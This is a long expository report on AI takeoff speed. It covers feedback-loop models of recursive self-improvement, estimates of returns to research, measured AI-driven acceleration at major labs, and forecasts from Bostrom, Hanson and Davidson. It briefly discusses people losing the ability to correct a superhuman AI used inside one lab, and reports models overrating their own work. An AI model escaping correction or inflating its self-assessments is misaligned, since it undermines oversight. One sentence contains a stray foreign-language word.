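*Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses the example of a bond to explain why most feedback loops don't behave like this. Someone who buys one $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year has a slightly higher income, but the income doesn't keep growing. If they reinvest the interest, it grows exponentially. Yudkowsky thought chip engineers who merely use computers were like the person who spends the interest. He guessed that if Intel's engineers received computers from ten years in the future, the next doubling might take 17 months instead of 18.

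The result changes if the engineers are themselves software running on the chips they design. The first doubling in chip speed would take 18 months, the second nine, and each later one half as long as the one before. After six doublings, the engineers would work 64 times as fast, so if chip research then stalled for ten subjective years, the delay would last about eight weeks on the calendar.

Yudkowsky called this scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". It assumes that robots, sensors and factories speed up along with the minds. If they don't, they limit how fast progress can go. A former Intel engineer replied in the discussion that the guess about Intel was wrong, because chip design depends heavily on simulation. He thought that with computers from ten years in the future, design cycles might run hundreds of times faster. But he assumed that manufacturing methods would develop no faster,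 since much of that work is physical experiments.

Yudkowsky's other reservation was that the scenario covers only faster minds, which he considered the less interesting part of the problem. He doubted that a chimpanzee could do in 100 years what a human does in 95. Chalmers's speed explosion differs from an intelligence explosion in the same way. Yudkowsky's engineers could double in speed dozens of times without having any idea that their slower selves could not have had.

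### Software that improves software

Chan and colleagues point out that new chips take years to reach a data centre, whereas a company can use better software in its own research almost immediately. Researchers therefore usually hold the number of chips fixed in recent models and ask whether software progress alone could keep accelerating.

The research group Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the question with AIs that each write one research paper a month. When they have written enough papers, the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many AIs. Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes more papers than the one before.

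| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed if the number triples | Time | Papers needed if the number rises by half | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

If each doubling requires three times as many papers as the last, progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If it requires only one and a half times as many, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and the model reaches infinity after eight months. The dividing line is a factor of exactly two, at which every doubling takes two months.

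The formula for research growth leads to the same dividing line. Applied to software, it says:

growth rate of software quality ∝ (research labour)^λ ÷ (software quality)^β

When AI does all the research, the labour depends on the software. On a fixed number of chips, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers, so labour is proportional to quality. Putting quality in place of labour gives:

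growth rate ∝ (software quality)^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, every improvement raises the growth rate, and each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. Researchers usually express this condition in terms of the *returns to research effort*, r, which is λ divided by β. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

Developers may use better software to make AIs more capable instead of more numerous. The derivation then also depends on the effective number of researchers rising in proportion to the gain in capability, an assumption that Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable.

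Progress can still be fast for a while if r is below 1. Forethought considers an AI that has just taken over all AI research, at a point when software quality doubles in a month. If r is 0.7, each later doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves roughly 30-fold in a bit under a year. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### How large r is

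The main estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their central values for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration in all three. The 90% intervals are wide, and only the one for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1. The interval for computer vision is 0.73 to 2.09, and the interval for the third subfield is 0.38 to 2.71. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

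Chan and colleagues calculated how fast progress would speed up at the average of the central estimates, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01:

1. The difference between the two is 0.39, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last.
2. The growth rate is ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings.
3. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as at the recent pace of software progress, nine doublings take about 17 months.

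At that point, AI would advance as much in about five weeks as it does in a year today. The 17 months begin only when AI does all of the research, so this would be a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale.

The result is sensitive to λ, which Ord and Tadepalli both assume can't exceed 1. With λ at 1 and β still at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and progress would slow very slightly. That value of r is probably too low, because growth data determine the ratio of λ to β better than they determine either number separately. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39, progress still becomes ten times as fast, but it takes about 23 months.

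The estimates of r may be too high because computing power grew so fast in the years the data cover. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. The estimates may also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after the main training run and the possibility that one brilliant AI researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

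Forethought guessed that r was roughly 1 to 4, and lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with no new chips. A summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports an alternative calculation based on the growth of a laboratory's inputs. If computing power accounts for about two thirds of research output, this calculation cuts the returns about threefold, to below 1. Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from their two measures of computing power, so it remains unclear whether such a correction is right.

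Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, translate this uncertainty into dates. For one assumed spread of values, they find a 74% chance that r is above 1. In those cases, the formula reaches infinity after a median of 17 months, but 15% of them take more than five years. Even when r is known, chance affects the timing. If progress comes in many improvements of 1% each, the time to infinity is between 15.5 and 17.9 months in 90% of cases. If each improvement doubles the quality of the software, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months. These figures illustrate a model and are not forecasts.

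### Efficiency and capability

All of these calculations put the quality of AI software into a single number, but Tadepalli splits it into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research an AI gets out of a given amount of computing, on the tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. For progress to keep accelerating on a fixed set of chips, both have to improve fast enough, so the slower one determines whether the acceleration continues.

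If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster and faster, but the tasks left to people limit overall progress. A mind that only gets faster runs into this problem. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, with no increase in the total amount of AI labour. In this model, progress can accelerate without research being fully automated, as long as the human share of tasks shrinks fast enough.

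Tadepalli estimated a return for each kind of improvement, again with 1 as the dividing line. Efficiency has recently grown only slightly faster than the research effort behind it, which gives a return of 1.07. This means that each doubling of the total research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and the loop needs at least 2. For capability, he combined METR's time horizon with data on how long research tasks take people. Each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that previously required people. The return on capability is 3.45, well above 1.

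Both figures are very uncertain. The 95% intervals run from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. In 49% of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published evidence, both returns were above 1. In 37%, only the return for capability was above 1. In 7% only efficiency was, and in the other 7% neither was. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because that figure depends on the ranges he chose.

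He also found that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The model doesn't include the computing power that experiments need, so it leaves out one of the main reasons the loop might fail.

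### Generation time

The formula for r treats the loop as continuous, as if every AI researcher benefited from an improvement the moment an AI found it. In practice, somebody has to build the improvement into a system, and often has to train that system first.

Forethought argues that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. If AI researchers made training 30 times as efficient, a company could use part of the gain to finish each run in a third of the time and the rest to train a model with ten times as much effective compute. If every run is shorter than the last, run length could eventually approach zero. Companies would also have a strong reason to shorten runs, because a system that took months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished.

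In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord considers what happens if the runs can't become arbitrarily short. He compares this to the howl that occurs when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. The sound has to travel from the speaker to the microphone before the system can amplify it again, so at 30 metres the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second. Listeners hardly notice steps that short, but in AI research the length of a step, or generation time, can be months.

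A continuous formula with r above 1 has a vertical asymptote, a date before which quality passes every finite level. Ord proves that a loop made of separate rounds has one only if it meets two conditions:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The improvements add up to an infinite one.

If the generation times add up to a finite total, the loop completes infinitely many rounds before a certain date, and by then the improvements have raised quality past every limit. Otherwise, the loop completes only finitely many rounds before any given date, and since each round adds a finite amount, quality is still finite. A minimum generation time therefore rules out an asymptote, however much each round achieves. With a minimum of one month, there can be at most 12 rounds in a year.

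Even if each generation takes less time than the one before, the total time may not be finite. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, halving indefinitely, add up to two years. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, continued in the same way, shrink more slowly and have no finite total. Ten such generations take 2.9 years, a thousand take 7.5 and a million take 14.4. The roboticist Hans Moravec had found the same threshold in his own models of machines that design machines. There is no asymptote if speed grows in proportion to the generation's number, so that the hundredth generation is 100 times as fast as the first, but there is one if speed grows with the square of that number.

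An asymptote is a property of the formula at infinity, and it is a poor guide to how fast a takeoff would be. In one of Ord's examples, the generation times are 1 ÷ n^1.01, which only just meet the condition for an asymptote. If the first generation takes a year, the asymptote is about 100 years away. Ord doesn't expect AI to become infinitely good, and he treats the asymptote as a sign that some limit missing from the model must take over before then.

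He argues that generation times probably have a floor. Loops in AI research range from seconds (changing the software around a model) to months (a better main training run) to decades (developing a successor to the light-based process that prints today's finest chips). An AI could repeat the shortest loops very often, but they change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon. He thinks progress will likely go through four phases. It starts out exponential at the human pace, then speeds up as automation shortens the generation time. When the generation time reaches its floor, progress becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off near some limit.

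### A minimum of one month

Suppose that the first generation takes four months, and that each new AI is twice as good as the last and needs half as long to build its successor. If generations can keep getting shorter, they take 4, 2, 1, 1/2 months and so on, and AI improves without limit as the total time approaches eight months. If no generation can take less than a month, they take 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 months and so on. AI is then 16 times as good as at the start after eight months, 256 times as good after one year, and about a million times as good after two.

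From the sixth month on, quality rises about 4,000-fold a year, compared with about sixfold for software at the recent pace of one doubling every 4.5 months. The minimum removes the asymptote but still allows progress far faster than any in the history of computing.

How far AI gets depends on what each generation adds. The table assumes one-month generations from the start.

| What each generation adds | Quality after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
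|---|---|---|---|
| The same fixed amount, equal to the starting level | 7 | 13 | 25 |
| One doubling | 64 | 4,096 | 17 million |
| One doubling, then two, then three and so on | 2 million | 3 × 10²³ | 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

The numbers in the bottom row are far past any plausible physical limit. In that row, the twelfth generation brings 12 doublings in a month, an average of one every two and a half days. An outside observer who saw the doubling time shrink towards zero might conclude that an asymptote was near, even though every AI had taken a month to build. Ord therefore recommends measuring generation times directly. He finds it quite plausible that each generation would improve by a fixed proportion, as in the middle row.

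Li and colleagues study a related delay, the time an improvement takes to reach the AI researchers who will use it. They prove that any fixed delay, however short, removes the asymptote from their model. Instead, once the process is well under way, the number of doublings is multiplied by r in every delay period. At an r of 1.39, the number of doublings doubles about every 6.4 months with a three-month delay, and about every 2.1 months with a one-month delay. In the one-month case, AI that had improved a thousandfold would have improved a millionfold some two months later, and a trillionfold two months after that.

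This result holds only if the delay applies to every improvement. The proof doesn't cover an AI that could use some of its improvements immediately, for instance by rewriting its own tools.

The same study calculates what would happen if a company assigned part of its AI workforce to other tasks, such as safety research. In the version without delay, diverting half of the AIs would move the asymptote from about 17 months to about 44, but would not remove it. To turn the explosion into steady exponential growth, the company would have to divert a larger share as the AIs' ability rose, reaching 47% at ten times the starting level and 85% at a thousand times.

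### What the loop would need to reach "minutes"

The next table continues the calculation by Chan and colleagues past the point where progress is ten times as fast, using their values for λ and β and no minimum generation time. These assumptions are favourable, since r stays at 1.39 throughout and delays never slow progress.

| Time the next doubling takes | Doublings completed | Software improvement so far | Time left before the asymptote |
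|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 0 | none | 19 months |
| 1 day | 18 | 260,000-fold | 4 days |
| 1 hour | 30 | 1 billion-fold | 4 hours |
| 1 minute | 45 | 35 trillion-fold | 4 minutes |

For progress to reach one doubling per minute, AI software would have to become tens of trillions of times better on the same chips, and r would have to stay well above 1 throughout. Forethought and Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows whether that happens after five doublings or fifty.

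The時間 per generation would have to fall just as dramatically. A one-hour takeoff with ten generations would leave six minutes to design, train, test and install each one, which is about 22,000 times shorter than a three-month training run. If the first generation took three months and each later one took half as long as the one before, reaching six minutes would take 14 or 15 generations and about six months in total. Having fewer generations would allow more time for each, but then a single generation would have to make most of the leap from human level to far beyond it.

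Better software also increases the number of copies of a mind much more than the speed of each one. By Erdil's rule, the time per token falls only with about the square root of a model's size. To raise the speedup from 3 to ten million by shrinking a model, developers would have to make it about ten trillion times smaller, but Kimi K2.6 has only a trillion weights. A loop that improves only software would therefore mostly add copies, and its progress would depend on how many of them can usefully work in parallel, which is the limit Trammell describes.

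Extreme serial speed would require new chips, and a self-improvement loop that includes making chips has to wait for factories. The chipmaker Taalas needs about two months just to put a new model on its existing design. AI could avoid that wait only if chips fast enough for an extreme speedup were already installed when it reached human level. Otherwise, the loop has to go through months or years of slower rounds before a round could take minutes.

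## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, which provides some evidence about how fast a self-improvement loop runs. The length of a takeoff depends on the pace of overall progress, but most published figures measure how quickly AI finishes single tasks or what share of a company's research it does. Both can be high without the company's models improving much faster.

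### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of performance on tasks is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent on every task six times and fits a curve of this kind to the results:

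chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (T ÷ H)^k)

T is the time the task takes a person, and k is how steeply the agent's success falls as tasks get longer. H is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year.

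A model with a horizon of 27 hours doesn't necessarily work for 27 hours or think faster than one with a horizon of one hour. A slow model that rarely makes mistakes can have a longer horizon than a fast one that makes more of them. METR says only that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. This is consistent with the token estimate of a threefold speedup for leading models in ordinary service. But much of the agents' advantage comes from taking fewer steps, since they often write a program in one go and look up less.

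METR's time horizon is relevant to serial thought because its long tasks aren't just collections of short, independent ones. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals the next fault.

METR's data give a more reliable estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing than of how long they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in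 *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI systems have almost as much trouble with two-minute tasks as with half-hour ones, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

### Results on the companies' own work

Work inside an AI company is messier than METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and automatic scoring and need no knowledge of an existing project. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's November results, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That suggests a time horizon of two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the part of the system that runs finished models.

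The gap is wider at a higher standard of reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the companies' in-house estimates of the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time with an extrapolation of METR's data. For the start of September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. Some of the companies' tasks may be impossible, which could greatly lower their estimates. If a fifth of the tasks had no solution, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 80% of them.

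Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

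METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, Infobae reported. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct Claude and review its code instead of writing code themselves.

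More code doesn't mean proportionally more research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the gain in research from an earlier figure, an eightfold rise in code per day from 2021–2024 to the second quarter of 2026. Under standard economic assumptions, he calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' total output. He assumed each line was as good and as concise as one written before 2025. If AI writes longer programs for the same purpose, the gain is smaller. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

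In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated AI's share of research and development as a whole. It estimated that Claude led 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If those models overrate their own work, as the ones in Epoch AI's test did, the true share is lower.

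OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* gives OpenAI's figures for the effort it hands over to agents. For every eight hours of human labour, the research organisation logged 3.1 agent-workdays. In June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. The median researcher who used coding agents used more than $600 worth a day at customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000 worth.

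eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure doesn't measure how many researchers the agents could replace. Even if an agent-workday were worth as much as a person's, giving OpenAI the equivalent of 4.1 times its human workforce, the pace of research would only double with a duplication penalty (λ) of 0.5. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its usage figures, and people there still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

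### The pace of overall progress

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) describes the evidence. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal index of capability had also risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company credited its score to more computing power and organisational investment.

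In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. His remark is hard to compare with a measured trend, because AI can contribute a great deal to new models that still arrive at the usual pace. The pace may also have picked up since the October report.

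The signs of acceleration are clearer at Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

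Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers are included, the figure falls to 1.4. This difference arises either because Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

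METR's staff guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though they thought other causes also contributed in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they were confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative.

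Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

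Data from OpenAI point in the same direction but are harder to interpret. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines how badly 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5 predict unseen text from the company's codebase after their main training runs. This error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Larger training runs, more code in the training data, or better research by people or AI could all produce such a change. The faster rate is also based on less than a year of data.

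Even at Anthropic's doubled pace, progress that would have taken a century takes 50 years, which is far slower than the speed-of-thought argument predicts.

### Why faster researchers change the overall pace so little

Amdahl's law is part of the explanation, because writing code is only one step in research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, addresses the rest by asking how much faster AI must have made Anthropic's researchers to double overall progress. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

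1. Models improve through better software and through more training compute. If each supplied half of the old rate of progress and only the software part speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If software supplied two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
2. Better software takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour. Going two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour.
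3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary increase at about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold speedup from the company's internal models, which is close to her result. Both figures are uncertain, because hers depends on assumptions about inputs that nobody outside the company can measure, and the staff may be misjudging how much time the models save them, as people often do with tools.

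The same steps can be run forwards. The table assumes that software and training compute each contributed half of the earlier progress. It doesn't account for new ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones are used up, which would lower every figure over time.

| Speedup of researchers' work | Pace of software progress | Pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
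| 10 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50 |

A laboratory whose researchers work twice as fast would therefore progress only about 20% faster, and a change that small is easy to miss in an index with a handful of models a year. DeepMind's steady trend is compatible with AI helping its researchers a good deal, but it is harder to reconcile with a tenfold speedup like the one Cotra infers for Anthropic.

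The square root in the second step is a convenient assumption. It corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of exactly 1, which falls between Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting estimates. If σ is lower, the figures in the bottom rows are much too high.

Cotra compares a tenfold gain in labour to a bubble in which Anthropic's researchers live through ten days for each day outside. This is the kind of speedup the speed-of-thought argument describes, but it has a different cause. Models generate text hardly any faster than in early 2024, so the gain has to come mostly from more numerous and more capable agents taking over work that people used to do.

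### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A doubled pace could be a one-time increase or the start of a continuing acceleration. Tom Cunningham and eight other economists studied the difference in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which two of them summarise in a note for METR (2026). They avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it to mean different things. Some mean any feedback from AI's abilities to AI's improvement, which would make Kavukcuoglu's remark unsurprising. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves without people.

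The economists ask instead whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". They break the feedback down into separate effects, and the one they consider most uncertain is the effect of better models on the speed of discovering better algorithms. The returns to research effort (r) express the same kind of threshold for research done entirely by AI, but people still do much of the work today.

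The threshold can be high. Suppose software progress rises with the square root of labour, as in Cotra's calculation, and each doubling of software quality makes the next improvement twice as hard. Every doubling then has to make the research workforce more than four times as productive, or progress stops accelerating. A gain of that size is conceivable while AI is still taking over tasks from people. Once AI does all the tasks, doubling efficiency provides only twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so the rest of the gain would have to come from those researchers becoming more capable.

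Nobody has shown how near the threshold is. The paper estimates its parameters but calls the estimates very loose and a first draft. It lists several ways an acceleration could fizzle out. Data, experiments or computing power could run short, or AI could become very good at research and development without improving as much at anything else. The paper doesn't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

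METR's staff saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, among other parts. The index also leaves open whether research will keep accelerating, because its factor of 1.9 is an average for the whole period since October 2025. A single jump at the start could produce the same average as a pace that was still rising at the end. Quarterly figures and the computing power behind each model would help to distinguish the two. Cunningham and his colleagues end their paper with a list of data they want the companies to publish.

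## Forecasts of takeoff, from minutes to decades

Nobody knows how far the present acceleration will go, and forecasts of how long takeoff will last run from minutes to decades. Forecasters differ over how fast AI will think and what will hold it back. They also define the start and end of takeoff differently, which makes some of their disagreements look larger than they are.

### Bostrom's equation

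The best-known case for a takeoff of minutes is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The argument rests on the equation that Thorstad criticised, which reads as follows in Bostrom's own terms:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort, and recalcitrance is the resistance to improvement. People supply the effort at first, but after what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so the effort grows as the system improves. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If it instead halves each time intelligence doubles, each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

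The equation allows a takeoff of minutes because it sets no minimum time. In the second case, the whole series takes twice as long as the first doubling, which means two years if that doubling takes a year and twenty minutes if it takes ten. To make minutes plausible, Bostrom needed reasons to expect very low recalcitrance around human level, and he suggested several. A project might lack only one key insight. Its AI might have read very little and could quickly absorb the internet. Or the first human-level system might need only a small part of the available computing power, so its owners could immediately speed it up or copy it.

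Little unread text would be left for a human-level model to learn from, because developers train language models on much of the internet long before the models reach that level. Some of the spare computing power remains. Chan and colleagues estimate that one company's chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers as soon as a model could do the work at today's running costs. That would suddenly increase the number of minds, but not the speed of each one.

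### One project or the whole economy

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the subject at length in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that one project's AI could improve its own design and leave the rest of the world behind within weeks or less. He concluded from human evolution that a modest change in design can bring an enormous gain in ability. A human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet only humans built a civilisation.

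Hanson replied that a capable mind consists of many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which take a long time to collect. Since firms copy and trade their improvements, he didn't expect any project to outgrow the rest of the economy on its own. But he still forecast fast growth for the economy as a whole. By his rough figures, the world economy doubled about every thousand years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Another speedup of that size would make it double about every three months.

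Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machines to think far faster than people. They disagreed because Hanson thought the exchange of innovations between many firms sets the pace, while Yudkowsky thought a good enough AI wouldn't need that exchange. The trading firm Jane Street hosted a live debate between them in 2011 and planned a new panel on the question for October 2026, according to a notice in *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026).

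Events since then have given both Hanson and Yudkowsky some support. The leading AI companies have close rivals, as Hanson expected. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, cite a lag of about four months for the best Chinese models, though they suspect the true gap is larger. But the same general-purpose models write software, prove theorems and design proteins, which looks more like the general ability Yudkowsky described than Hanson's large collection of separate tools.

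According to AI Impacts, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of the gradual view in 2018. He counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. World output now grows about 3% a year and takes more than 20 years to double. Doubling in four years would require 19% growth a year, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be the fastest growth in the history of the world economy.

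He argued that before anyone builds an AI that can double output in a year, someone will have built a somewhat worse one that is already extremely valuable, and businesses will be using it. He expected the gap between the two to be years. Economic history mostly fits this pattern. AI Impacts looked for times when output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found such jumps only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, periods for which the figures for world output are little more than guesses.

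The test may miss what matters most about takeoff. If a company built AI far beyond human level and used it only for its own research, economic output would hardly change. People could lose the ability to correct such a system while the economy was still growing at 3% a year.

### Forecasts based on computing power

Tom Davidson's 2023 forecast, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, measures takeoff by what AI can do instead of what the economy produces. Takeoff begins when AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy, and ends when it could do all of them. The model uses *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by software quality. If full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, takeoff lasts four years. Takeoff is shorter if AI speeds up research along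 the way.

Assuming that AI reaches full automation by 2100, Davidson gave a 10% chance of a takeoff shorter than three months, 25% for less than a year, 50% for less than three years and 80% for less than ten. He called the three-month figure especially unreliable. He also gave odds for takeoff measured from 20% to 100% automation of AI research. Measured this way, the same forecast gives a 10% chance of a takeoff shorter than a year. This period starts earlier than the first, because AI will probably be doing much more than 20% of AI research by the time it can do 20% of all cognitive work.

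In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected automated researchers to fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. He imagined the equivalent of about 100 million human researchers, who would soon think at ten or more times human speed. He saw computing power for experiments as the most important bottleneck, but thought the automated researchers could use the same chips about ten times as effectively as people do, which would be enough to sustain that pace.

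The most detailed odds come from Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. They start from the day when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, and they assume the company gets no new chips. Three quantities determine the result:

- **The initial speedup of software progress.** Their range is 2 to 32, with a median of 8.
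- **The returns to research effort (r).** They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and see about a 60% chance that progress keeps accelerating, at least for a while.
- **The room for improvement.** They guess that software could become between a million and 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) times as efficient before it reaches its limits.

Thirty AIs running at 30 times human speed do 900 times as much thinking as the person they replace. The model's median speedup is 8, which is less than the cube root of 900, so the estimate already includes a very large discount for duplicated work and scarce computing power.

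Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that AI will make at least three years of progress, measured at the recent overall pace, within one year, and a 40% chance that it will do so within four months. For ten years of progress, the chances are about 20% within one year and 10% within four months. They think progress won't average 30 times the recent pace over a year without a major new paradigm. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so 30 years of progress would multiply it by 10³⁰. They don't put much faith in the exact numbers, and they consider the room for improvement their most uncertain input.

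They also describe what six years of progress might do, using guesses by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A company that starts with 30,000 AIs thinking at 30 times human speed would end up with 30 million, all far more capable than any human expert, thinking at 120 times human speed. The number of AIs would grow a thousandfold, but their speed only fourfold. Each AI would still need ten months to think for a subjective century.

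### *AI 2027* and its revisions

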